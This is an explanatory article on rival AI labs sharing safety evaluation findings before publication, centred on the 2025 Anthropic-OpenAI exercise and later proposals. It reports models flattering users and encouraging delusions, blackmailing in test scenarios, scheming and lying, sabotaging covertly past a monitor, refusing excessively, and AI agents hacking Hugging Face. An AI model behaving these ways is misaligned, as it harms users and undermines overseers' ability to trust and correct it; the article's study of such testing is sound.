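# Sharing Safety Findings with a Rival AI Lab Before Publication, and What It Does to the Report

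## What draft sharing between rival labs is, and the first documented case

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and each company mostly tests its own. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, which describes a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, most often on the day of release. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and its competitor OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also ran in-house safety tests on each other's models. They exchanged the results and then published separate reports on the same day.

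Testing of this kind is called a cross-lab evaluation. In a pre-publication exchange, the testing lab shows the other company its results or draft text before the public sees them. This is useful because a lab can easily run an unfamiliar model badly, and the model's developers are the people most likely to notice. But the developers would also prefer a kinder report. Softening occurs when the exchange makes a finding read as less serious even though the evidence hasn't changed. The case for early sharing depends a good deal on how often softening occurs.

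The 2025 exercise is the only exchange between rival developers documented in detail. Much more is on record about how developers deal with outside evaluators, organisations that test or investigate a developer without competing with it. The real examples of what a company may do with someone else's draft come from those dealings.

### The parties and their rights

The testing lab is the developer that runs the tests and writes the report. The tested company is the developer whose model or conduct the report is about. In the 2025 exercise, each company played both roles, so each had findings about the other.

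A review right is what the tested company may do with a draft. There are five levels, and the lowest is advance notice. The tested company learns what will be published and when, and can prepare its press office, but the testing lab has not offered to change anything. For example, the lab might send a finished report on Monday and publish it on Thursday. The next level is factual correction, where the tested company may point out errors and expect the testing lab to fix them. If a lab had credited one model's scores to another, the models' owner could ask for the right label but not for gentler wording. Both examples are hypothetical, and companies in the documented cases held wider rights than these.

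A tested company that comments on a draft may also object to its wording, emphasis or interpretation, and the authors decide how to respond. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Two of the investigators were from the evaluation nonprofit METR and one was from Redwood Research, a safety research group. In response to OpenAI's feedback on the draft, they made corrections and edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

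Redaction lets the company remove specific material, normally because it is confidential. In the same investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. Wijk and colleagues therefore opened with a redaction statement, a published sentence on whether material important to the conclusions had been removed. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted no such material beyond what the text noted. Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in its earlier report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of them affected the conclusions or the tone.

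The strongest form of control is approval, which means the report cannot appear until the tested company agrees to it. In November 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of METR's post on the model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Companies still disagree about how much control they should have. Reuters reported in October 2026, in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, that Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before, while OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text.

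METR explained in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check the post for confidential material and leave its conclusions about risk alone. METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Without the footnote, readers of the post could not have known whether OpenAI had a veto.

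### Sharing results and sharing a draft

A lab can share all its results with a rival without showing it any of the report, though people tend to talk about "sharing the findings" as a single act.

Results are the scores, the transcripts and a description of how the tests ran. A tested company that sees them can notice that the tester misconfigured a tool, or that an alarming score comes from a strange setting. Draft text also shows how the authors frame a finding through order, emphasis, comparisons, caveats and tone. If a model made formatting errors in 6% of its conversations, for example, the authors can put that number in the opening summary or in a paragraph on limitations, and they can blame the model or the test. A rival that has seen the draft can ask the authors to move the sentence, as well as dispute the number.

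Neither kind of sharing gives the rival a veto. A testing lab can send its rival the full text and ignore every comment it gets back. The rival has a right of approval only if the labs agree to one separately. In METR's case, that right came with a non-disclosure agreement and sensitive information that OpenAI had shared for the evaluation, but METR could still publish anything that relied only on access that had since become public. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested models that anyone could pay to use, so the usual reason for an approval right, protecting secrets the tester learned, was much weaker.

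What the 2025 reports document is an exchange of results. Whether any draft text changed hands is unknown.

### The exercise of summer 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI each published a report on the exercise in 2025. Anthropic's is *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues), and OpenAI's has almost the same title.

The testing took place in June and early July 2025. Anthropic examined two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Anthropic left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work with the interface that Anthropic's tools supported best. OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each lab also ran its own models on the same tests for comparison. OpenAI mostly ran the Claude models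 with reasoning switched on, while Anthropic ran the Claude models with reasoning switched off in its largest set of tests.

Both labs tested the models through the public API, the interface that software developers use, rather than through the ChatGPT or Claude apps. Each company also relaxed some of the safety filters that sit outside its models, because those filters would have interrupted the tests. The results therefore describe models with part of their protection removed, and a customer using the finished product might never have seen the same behaviour. Both labs studied propensities, meaning what a model would try to do given the chance, but did not try to estimate how often that chance would arise in ordinary use.

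The labs exchanged results before publication. Anthropic disclosed this in a single sentence, saying it wanted to reduce "the chances of major misunderstandings in the use of either company's models". The phrase "in the use of" suggests that the aim was to let each lab check whether the other had operated its models properly, which is narrower than agreeing on conclusions. Bowman and colleagues did not disclose when the exchange happened, how long each side had, or whether either could comment on the other's wording.

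OpenAI's report does not mention the exchange, but it supports Anthropic's account. It came out on the same day as Anthropic's report, yet it contains a long passage on what OpenAI learned from Anthropic's tests, including unusual categories such as spirituality and whistleblowing. Unless OpenAI's staff wrote that passage within hours, they had Anthropic's results beforehand.

In the acknowledgements of Anthropic's report, Bowman and colleagues thanked three people at OpenAI, and one at the evaluation company Apollo Research, for facilitating the exercise. They thanked two other people for input on the text and listed no OpenAI affiliation for either. This is consistent with OpenAI having seen the numbers without changing the prose, but it is weak evidence, and acknowledgements seldom name a company's lawyers. Better evidence would be a log of each change the tested company requested and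 how the authors responded. Neither report contains such a log, and neither lab is known to have published one separately. Without one, outsiders can compare the wording of the two reports but cannot see what either looked like before the exchange.

Both reports appeared on 27 August 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, published the same day, treated the collaboration as a rare exception to the companies' intense competition.

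### What Anthropic found

Newer models have since replaced every model in the exercise, so the findings describe those models as of mid-2025 and can't be used to judge what either company sells now.

Most of Anthropic's evidence came from an automated auditor, a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual training to refuse requests. Bowman and colleagues gave it a short description of a situation to explore, and it played the user in a long conversation with the model under test. It could also write the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and make up the results of any tools the model under test tried to use. Another copy of Claude Opus 4 read the transcripts and scored them for particular behaviours. The published scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns (16 for each side) and another 250 of 80 turns, pooled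 together.

An Anthropic model was therefore grading a competitor's models. To limit bias, the researchers hid each model's identity from the grader, which worked except in the rare cases where a model named itself in its answers. They made only limited claims about the absolute scores, because the auditor worked from 250 starting instructions that they called fairly arbitrary, and a different 250 would have produced different averages. Clear differences between models were more informative because every model was tested with the same set.

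The researchers found none of the six models egregiously misaligned, their term for the worst case. OpenAI's o3 often did as well as Anthropic's best public models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, mainly because they cooperated with plainly harmful requests more readily than the researchers had expected when a system prompt encouraged them to. On many measures, o4-mini was also weaker than o3. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same failures but resisted more. Claude Sonnet 4 was roughly as cautious as o3.

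o3's caution also made it refuse inappropriately more often. The grader gave it a high score for inappropriate refusal in about 4% of transcripts, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. The scenarios were deliberately extreme, so both rates were presumably lower in everyday use.

Sycophancy, meaning flattering users and agreeing with them too easily, was common in models from both companies. Bowman and colleagues exempted o3 from this criticism in their summary, but in the body of the report they described a conversation in which o3 kept validating a simulated user's increasingly implausible suspicions. In the more worrying cases, a model first advised a user with apparent delusions to seek help, then began to encourage the beliefs some turns later. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. All the models also occasionally reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being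 told to, Claude Opus 4 somewhat more often than the others.

Anthropic also ran three smaller sets of tests. One used hand-built fictional scenarios in which a model could resort to blackmail; o3 did so in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. The researchers had altered the scenarios to get those two models to work in them at all, so their rates can't be compared directly with the other models'. They preferred to treat these scenarios as proof that the behaviour exists, not as a measurement of how misaligned each model was.

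Another set used a second auditor, based on Claude Sonnet 4, which received no scenarios and looked for ways to make a model misbehave. It ran 50 times against each model, with about a hundred turns per run. o3 had shown an advantage elsewhere but did no better than the Claude 4 models in this set, so its overall result depended somewhat on which of Anthropic's tools a reader trusted. The remaining set, which tested whether a model could carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing, ran into a technical problem that affected much of Anthropic's work.

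### How the test setup disadvantaged OpenAI's models

A model that uses tools, such as a file browser or a command line, has to request them in a format that the surrounding software, called a scaffold, can recognise. OpenAI's API has a dedicated mechanism for these requests, separate from the text of the conversation. For most of its tests, Anthropic instead adapted a simple text-only scaffold that its staff had built and optimised for Claude, which put tool requests and results in the conversation itself. Special tags marked where a request began and ended, and the system prompt included instructions for using them.

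OpenAI's models had to follow an unfamiliar convention, and they sometimes failed. About 6% of GPT-4o and o3 transcripts contained an obvious mistake of this kind, and the rate was somewhat higher in conversations where the model tried to use a tool. Typically, the model wrote that it was using a tool and then ended its turn without producing the request. Repeating the instruction often got the model to continue.

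The reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were also handicapped because Anthropic's software did not preserve their reasoning text from one turn to the next. On long tasks, they had to continue without their earlier reasoning.

Bowman and colleagues described the arrangement as reasonably common among outside users of the API, but also as an important limitation, because it put OpenAI's models in a harder setting than the one they were meant for. They thought it complicated the elaborate tests of deception and self-preservation. The auditor and the grader had also had trouble with those scenarios, so the team published no scores for them. They did not think the arrangement substantially changed the results on misuse or sycophancy, which makes sense for sycophancy, since a model can flatter a user without a working tool.

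On a test of dangerous ability, the handicap could make OpenAI's models look safer. The sabotage test, called SHADE-Arena, gave each model an innocent main task and a harmful side task to complete without a monitoring model noticing. Anthropic did use both companies' built-in tool mechanisms for this test, but it still could not preserve reasoning between turns. The Claude models succeeded at the hidden task significantly more often, which made them look more dangerous. The researchers attributed most of the gap to their own infrastructure, in which OpenAI's models were less able to do anything complicated, harmful or otherwise.

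A pre-publication exchange should be a good way to catch this kind of fault, since OpenAI's engineers would recognise a badly formatted tool request at once. Neither lab has disclosed whether those engineers pointed it out or Anthropic had already found it.

### What OpenAI found

The most quoted result from OpenAI's side is that the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time in its tests of hallucination, the confident statement of false facts. OpenAI used two sets of questions. One asked for details about real people, such as a birth date or a doctoral adviser, and the other asked for short facts with a single correct answer. The models had no access to the web or other tools.

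OpenAI counted a refusal as better than a wrong answer, and credited the Claude models with very low hallucination rates on the questions about people. But it objected that so many refusals made the models less useful. On the same questions, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, along with more false ones. On the short facts, the ratio of right to wrong answers was roughly equal for o3 and the two Claude models, so the main difference was how often they tried to answer. Refusal rates also varied a lot by subject. Both Claude models refused about a third of history questions, while on music Claude Opus 4 refused 62% and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 81%. OpenAI noted that the short-fact test was almost trivial for current models with web access.

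OpenAI ran jailbreaking tests, which use prompts designed to get a model to bypass its safeguards. One test disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 different ways. The two Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff reviewed the failures by hand and concluded that most of the gap came from the automatic grader, which tended to mark a polite redirection as a failure and a blunt refusal as a success. Claude models redirected more often, so they lost more points. OpenAI explained this problem instead of simply publishing the raw ranking, which favoured its own models. In a second test, a simulated student tried to get a maths tutor to give away answers. Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning did extremely well on it and beat Claude Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin.

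The Claude models were strongest at following a developer's instructions when a user pushed against them. In one test of whether a model would reveal a secret password, both Claude models and o3 earned a perfect score of 1.000.

The last group of tests measured scheming, in which a model takes a forbidden action or lies about what it has done. OpenAI had designed 13 artificial situations with Apollo Research and ran each one 100 times per model. It found almost no difference between the two companies' models. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest scheming rates overall, while Claude Opus 4 with reasoning enabled and o4-mini had higher rates.

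OpenAI's tests were also biased by being built around its own models, but much of that bias worked against OpenAI. Its staff had developed nearly all the scheming situations by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller reasoning models. The prompts that set users against developers came from human testers who had worked on particular models, and OpenAI replayed the same prompts to Claude. People had picked the short-fact questions because they were hard for ChatGPT. A test built around one model's known weaknesses will often miss another's, so Claude's good scores on some of these tests should count for less. OpenAI also gave up one advantage to keep the comparison fair. Its models accept a separate "developer message" that Claude models lacked, and o3 scored above 0.98 on the tutoring test with it, but OpenAI based the comparison on the scores without it.

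Both labs declined to rank the models precisely. OpenAI wrote that sweeping claims from its results would not be appropriate, and Bowman and colleagues wrote that they wanted broad impressions of which behaviours were present. That was the right decision given the scaffold on one side and the recycled prompts on the other, and it also limits what anyone could prove by comparing the two sets of scores.

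### GPT-5 and the prospects for a repeat

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, after the testing but before the reports were published, so the reports described faults in models that already had a successor. Anthropic had criticised OpenAI's models for cooperating with misuse and for sycophancy, and OpenAI replied in its own report that GPT-5 had improved on both. Anthropic had not tested GPT-5, so those claims relied on OpenAI's own statements and measurements. Anthropic made similar but more limited claims about its own newer model, Claude Opus 4.1, which it had tested after the exercise ended. It reported significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy.

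A delay of about seven weeks is short for academic publishing but long for AI development. Neither company disclosed how much of that time went to exchanging results and how much to analysis and writing.

Anthropic welcomed the precedent but was cautious about repeating it. Bowman and colleagues expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of the company's safety testing, because it took a lot of organising and often required expertise in models that Anthropic's staff did not know well. They thought releasing test materials openly would scale better, because other developers and outside evaluators could then run them without coordination. OpenAI found the tests mostly straightforward to run and wanted more standardised scaffolding for the next round. The two companies later came close to a formal agreement to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI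 and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

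## Deciding whether to show a rival the findings before publication

Suppose a lab has tested a competitor's model through the public API and found a safety problem. The competitor may not know about the tests. The lab can publish at once, send the competitor the results and wait for a reply, or send a draft of the report as well. It can also ask an outside evaluator to check the work and tell the competitor nothing until publication day.

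A lab that waits can still share its findings later, but it can't take them back once a rival has read them. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had some protection because they had agreed to test each other, and each had something to lose if the other behaved badly. A lab that tests a rival without being tested in return doesn't have that protection. Nobody has measured what rivals do with unfavorable findings they see before publication, so the arguments for and against sharing rest mostly on incentives and on how these companies have treated each other in other dealings.

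### Reasons to share

The best reason to share is that the rival's engineers can find mistakes in the test setup. In the 2025 exercise, an OpenAI engineer could have spotted the problem with the tool format from only a few transcripts. A lab that learns of such a fault after publication has to correct a report that journalists have already summarised, and many of their readers will never see the correction.

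A more careful lab or an outside evaluator could catch some of these mistakes without the rival, but neither knows the model as well as its developers do. The bigger problem is that the rival has a reason to report only some of the mistakes it finds. The setup fault in Anthropic's sabotage test, for instance, probably made OpenAI's models look safer than they were, and a company gains nothing by pointing out an error like that. If the rival reports only the mistakes that hurt its results, the report can end up biased in its favour even when every correction is accurate. The testing lab can reduce this bias by asking specific questions, such as whether the tool format and reasoning settings were right, and by checking for errors that favour the rival itself.

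Early notice also gives the rival time to fix a dangerous flaw before attackers can read about it. This argument is strong when the rival can act within days, for example by adding a filter or switching off a tool. It is much weaker for habits a model picked up in training, since changing those may take a new model. The rival might also accept the warning and do nothing. The testing lab should therefore set a publication date when it sends the warning, and postpone publication only if the rival shows that it is working on a fix.

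The rival may also know things that outsiders don't, for example that its consumer product has a filter the API lacks or that a newer version behaves differently. In 2025, OpenAI answered Anthropic's criticisms by pointing to its newer model, GPT-5. Outsiders often can't verify such claims in time, and a company facing criticism will have many of them. The testing lab can print them as the company's response instead of working them into its own findings, so that readers know who is vouching for them.

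### Reasons to hold back

Waiting for a rival's comments delays publication, and developers replace their models quickly. In July 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez noted in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI had all released new models within the previous month. A report delayed by two months may describe a model that many customers have stopped using. The testing lab can keep the delay short by letting the rival examine transcripts while the report is still being written, and by publishing without a reply if the deadline passes.

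Advance warning also helps the rival's press office, which can draft a rebuttal or brief friendly reporters. Some of this helps readers too, since they are better off seeing the rival's answer alongside the accusation. The main danger is that the rival publishes its own, milder account first, and reporters then treat the testing lab's report as old news. The lab can ask for an embargo, an agreement that neither side will publish before a set time. If the rival refuses, the lab should give it much shorter notice.

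The rival may also press the lab to soften the report. The lab can limit this by sending the results but not the draft, because the rival can't request changes to wording it hasn't seen. In a mutual exchange, each lab holds unpublished findings about the other, and both may soften their reports without being asked. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article for investors, Ehsan (2026) warned that two dominant labs could end up certifying each other, which would raise barriers for smaller companies without making anyone much safer.

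The two companies cooperate when it suits them both. The Information reported in 2026 that they had lobbied in Washington for government reviews to cover the models of lagging competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. Lobbying together is very different from trading favourable write-ups, but it is a good reason to let someone outside the two companies see the results too.

A rival that reads the transcripts also learns what the tests look for, and could train its next model to pass them without making it any safer. To reduce this risk, the testing lab can show only a sample of the transcripts and keep some scenarios for testing later models. A lab that plans to release its test materials openly, the approach Bowman and colleagues favoured, loses little by showing them to a rival first.

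### The rival's control over API access

A lab that tests a competitor's model normally uses the competitor's API, under terms of service that the competitor writes and enforces. If the lab wants to test next year's model too, it has a reason to keep a good relationship with the competitor.

Developers sometimes cut off a rival's access to their models. In August 2025, Anthropic restricted OpenAI's access to Claude over violations of its terms of service, a dispute that SQ Magazine mentioned in its coverage of the two companies' joint tests. The tests had finished by then, and both reports still came out later that month.

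A year later, OpenAI told Musk's company SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool SpaceX had bought. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that OpenAI planned this because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November 2026, extended the deadline, and in December signed a new agreement that kept its models available in the tool, by then called Grok Build. SpaceX accepted stronger restrictions on how it could use the models and their outputs.

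In both disputes, the supplier itself judged whether its competitor had broken the rules. Neither dispute was about a safety report, and no developer is publicly known to have cut off a rival because of one. But a supplier's rules can limit research directly. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), Anthropic has restricted the use of its model Claude Fable 5 for frontier AI development because it feared helping other developers build powerful systems without comparable safeguards. Whether the restriction would cover a rival's safety tests depends on how broadly Anthropic applies it.

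Keeping the findings secret until publication doesn't remove this leverage, since the rival can still cut off access once it reads the report. Sharing early lets the rival do this while the lab may still need to run tests, so the lab should finish its main runs and save the transcripts first. If the rival then points out a real mistake, the lab will need access again to repeat the affected tests. The safest solution is for the rival to guarantee that access in a contract before testing starts.

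### What each kind of finding calls for

**An exploitable flaw** is one that a stranger could use after reading about it, such as a prompt that reliably gets a model to explain how to build a weapon. The testing lab should tell the rival straight away, before finishing its report. Security researchers have long handled ordinary software flaws roughly this way. The rival needs the exact prompts to reproduce the problem, so there is no point in protecting the test method here, but the rival doesn't need the draft. If the deadline passes without a fix, the lab can still publish that the flaw exists and how serious it is, without including the prompts. The lab should also try the prompts on its own models and may have to warn other developers, because a prompt that works on one company's model can work on another's.

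**A behavioural tendency** is a pattern across many conversations, such as sycophancy. Publishing it gives attackers little they can use, and the rival probably can't retrain its model within a comment period, so there is little reason for a long delay. But these findings depend heavily on how the test is set up. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's averages depended heavily on its choice of starting instructions. The rival should therefore see the transcripts, settings and instructions given to the grader, and have a short, fixed time to respond. If it disputes the interpretation but not the facts, the lab can print the disagreement and publish on schedule. The comment period should be very short when ordinary users may already be being harmed, for instance because a model encourages their delusions.

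A testing lab should be most skeptical of findings that make a rival look worse by comparison, because the lab benefits from them. Comparisons also tend to lose their caveats when others repeat them. Anthropic and OpenAI both avoided a precise ranking in 2025, but a year later the Indian newspaper Mint reduced the exercise to one sentence, which said Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules, and OpenAI's were more likely to help with harmful requests.

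The rival should see both companies' scores and exactly how the lab ran each model, so it can check whether the conditions were equal. It doesn't need to see the paragraph that compares the scores, because that is the part it would most want to change. Having an outside evaluator rerun a sample of the tests on both companies' models would improve the comparison more than the rival's comments would, because the evaluator has no product in it.

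**An incident that harmed third parties** is different because the victims need the news more than the rival does. Suppose a competitor had been the first to notice OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026. It should have called both companies at the same time, so that Hugging Face could protect its systems and OpenAI could stop the agents. OpenAI could reasonably have asked to correct the timeline afterwards, but it should have had no say over when the victims found out.

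Legal risk is also highest after an incident, so the tested company's lawyers are likely to read any draft closely. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that its attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". In a case like this, the testing lab should share logs and dates but not the draft.

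There is no common system for reporting such incidents. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that OpenAI has proposed international standards for classifying, tracking and reporting them. Mint reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed a formal process for disclosing significant incidents to government. For now, apart from any reporting the law requires, a lab that discovers an incident largely has to decide for itself whom to tell.

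### Musk's proposals for testing before release

When a lab tests a competitor's public model, customers may already have run into the problems it reports. Musk wants competitors to test models before release, when the developer can still postpone the launch.

Musk set out a version of the idea in an interview with *The Economist*, published on 23 July 2026. As Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, leading companies would get a week or two of early access to each other's new models and hold a call every few weeks about safety and security. The government would act only if a company had flagged a security issue and the developer wasn't working on it, so the developer would hear about the problem first and have a chance to fix it. Musk doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was ready, and he wanted the scheme to start immediately.

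Musk went into more detail in an interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles in mid-September. 李 recounts it at length in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*. In his proposal, each developer would open its API to competitors before release so they could run their own safety tests on the model. Musk compared this to having someone else proofread a book, because authors stop seeing their own mistakes. He also worried that developers tune models to particular benchmarks until the models merely learn to pass them. Tuning a model this way is harder when several teams bring different tests.

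La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports Musk's proposal that large AI companies test models. The companies he had in mind were xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese developers. Any tester that saw cause for concern would raise the alarm. Musk said the system might not be perfect, but he thought it would be far more likely to find problems. He also acknowledged that his competitors had not agreed to it.

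Musk relied on the threat of lawsuits to make developers take the warnings seriously. Ehsan quotes him as arguing that if a lab released a model after a rival had raised a red flag, "the liability in that case would be enormous". This is plausible, since a company that had received a written warning would struggle to claim that it didn't know about the danger.

But the same threat gives companies a reason to avoid being warned. Ehsan points out that the first lab to join creates a paper trail that its competitors avoid by staying out, and concludes that the scheme will be unstable unless a rule covers everyone. Liability would also make labs in the scheme fight harder to soften the wording of reports, since a jury could eventually read them and the word "serious" would do more damage than "an area for improvement".

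Another objection is that a competitor isn't independent in the way an outside evaluator is, although *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026) described the proposal as an independent safety checkpoint. A competitor could exaggerate a problem to hold up a launch. A week or two is also very little time for testers to learn how to run an unfamiliar model. Anthropic had longer in 2025 and still put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. The developer would need to see the evidence quickly, and someone other than the rival would need to repeat the test before anyone delayed a release because of the result.

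Developers would also worry about their secrets. Ehsan argues that privileged access reveals a model's capabilities, safeguards and weaknesses to a competitor. It could also allow distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to 李, Musk answered that companies could detect any attempt at distillation by auditing the logs. That would deter obvious copying. But a large safety test can also involve more than a thousand long conversations, so an auditor would have to distinguish testing from distillation.

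Musk also suggested making the safety tests open source so that more companies could take part. This would help outsiders check a rival's alarming result, but it would also help developers tune their models to the tests, which was one of the problems he wanted to solve. His comparison with Hollywood's film ratings is loose too, because a board run by the studios' trade association, rather than rival studios, rates the films.

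The idea has supporters. Ehsan reported that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called it the smartest safety idea in months. Still, it would go well beyond what companies do now. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, shares information about threats and vulnerabilities, but Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that its members don't show each other unreleased models and that xAI isn't a member.

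Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed embedded evaluators instead. These are outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that they can see source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, depending on the evaluation, and that Apollo has access to some unreleased models. None of the four is a rival developer, so OpenAI takes less commercial risk by letting them in. But they depend on OpenAI for access, and they may not know what a competitor's engineers have learned from building similar systems.

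### The unfinished agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic

The agreement that The Information described in September 2026 was narrower than Musk's plan. *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, from the South Korean broadcaster SBS, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers worked earlier in 2026 on a legally binding agreement to look for vulnerabilities and hidden dangers in each other's models. Each company would get API access to the other's commercially available models and would keep none of the other's data. *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, adds that the agreement excluded unreleased models.

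A binding right of access would have partly solved the leverage problem, at least while the contract lasted. But if the promise not to keep data covered the model's answers, a testing lab might have had to delete the transcripts it needed to defend a disputed finding. None of the reported terms covers whether the tested company would see findings before publication, or what it could do about them.

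Sources disagree about what happened to the agreement. Rai and Mint reported that the companies were still negotiating, and Rai added that the details might change. On 24 September, Ehsan wrote that the companies had abandoned the deal. His source was a summary on a podcast, The AI Daily Brief, which described the reasons as unknown, but he blamed legal and commercial risk.

SBS is more cautious. It reports that a person familiar with the talks did not know whether the companies had concluded the agreement before the July hacking incident, and that both companies declined to comment. That fits the original headline, which said only that the two had "neared" a deal. The talks clearly reached the lawyers, but there isn't good evidence that they were still going in September or that either company had called them off. Neither company is known to have announced a signed agreement as of early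 December 2026.

The companies were cooperating in other ways. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said at a briefing in mid-September that joint safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been under way for several weeks. That work started well after the lawyers' talks and does not necessarily involve testing each other's models.

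### Whether rivals can trust each other

Even with a signed contract, someone at the testing lab has to decide what an ambiguous transcript means. Shaya Zarkesh, who led an internal research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in 2026, doubts that the company judges its competitors fairly. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he argued that Anthropic justifies building frontier models partly by its distrust of the other companies that might lead, so it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them. A kinder view of OpenAI, for example, would make Anthropic's own work harder to defend. He thought the same pressure affected individual employees, and wrote that he hadn't recognised the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left.

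The letter is about how labs could agree to slow AI development, and it is one former employee's opinion. But if he is right, Anthropic's staff would tend to read an unclear result about an OpenAI model as a bad sign, and showing the result to OpenAI first would be an easy way to check that reading. The 2025 report is some evidence against him, because a lab determined to think the worst of its rival would be unlikely to publish such a favourable verdict on OpenAI's o3.

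Zarkesh also praised OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well a model predicts text, without assurance that competitors would do the same. He saw this as an act of good faith but noted that OpenAI might expect to benefit from a slowdown based on that measure. A lab that shares safety findings first takes a similar risk and may have similarly mixed motives.

Publishing without warning the rival has drawbacks too. In a passage quoted by EconoTimes, he warned that a company will struggle to set an example for competitors it has alienated. A lab that surprises a competitor with a damaging report might gain a few days but lose the cooperation it needs for its next test. A lab that doesn't yet trust a competitor can first share the results of one low-stakes test and see whether the competitor respects the embargo before sending anything more sensitive.

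## Competition law, confidentiality and the industry's sharing agreement

Six large AI developers have a standing agreement to warn each other about certain dangers. They signed it in March 2025 through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, which had spent about a year working out the scope with the companies' experts and lawyers. The agreement is much narrower than the exchange Anthropic and OpenAI carried out a few months later.

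No known court ruling addresses the exchange of safety findings between AI developers before publication. This section relies on the Forum's own account of its agreement, statements by US officials, lawyers' analysis and general principles of US law.

### What the Forum's members share

The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sharing is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

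- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. A member might pass on details of a hacking group and its methods.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

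The agreement also limits what members can do with the information they receive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, fixing flaws in a member's own systems and designing safety evaluations. Publication isn't on the list. A member might argue that it falls under safety research, which is permitted, but it would be unwise to rely on that without asking first.

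In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It later claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but gave no figures and didn't identify a flaw that a member had fixed because of a warning. It has described the agreement publicly without reproducing the text, so outsiders can't check the deadlines, the confidentiality terms or the penalty for breaking them. These claims, made by an industry group about its own programme, are decent evidence that sharing happens but weak evidence of how much it helps.

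The Forum has also explored preliminary briefings on its members' publications, and it helped notify researchers at other companies about jailbreaks Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's threat intelligence reports. These efforts are closer to a pre-publication exchange, but they resemble advance notice, and the Forum did not mention any right to comment on the text.

None of the three categories includes draft evaluation reports. A jailbreak described in a draft would itself qualify, but a paragraph comparing two companies' scores would not.

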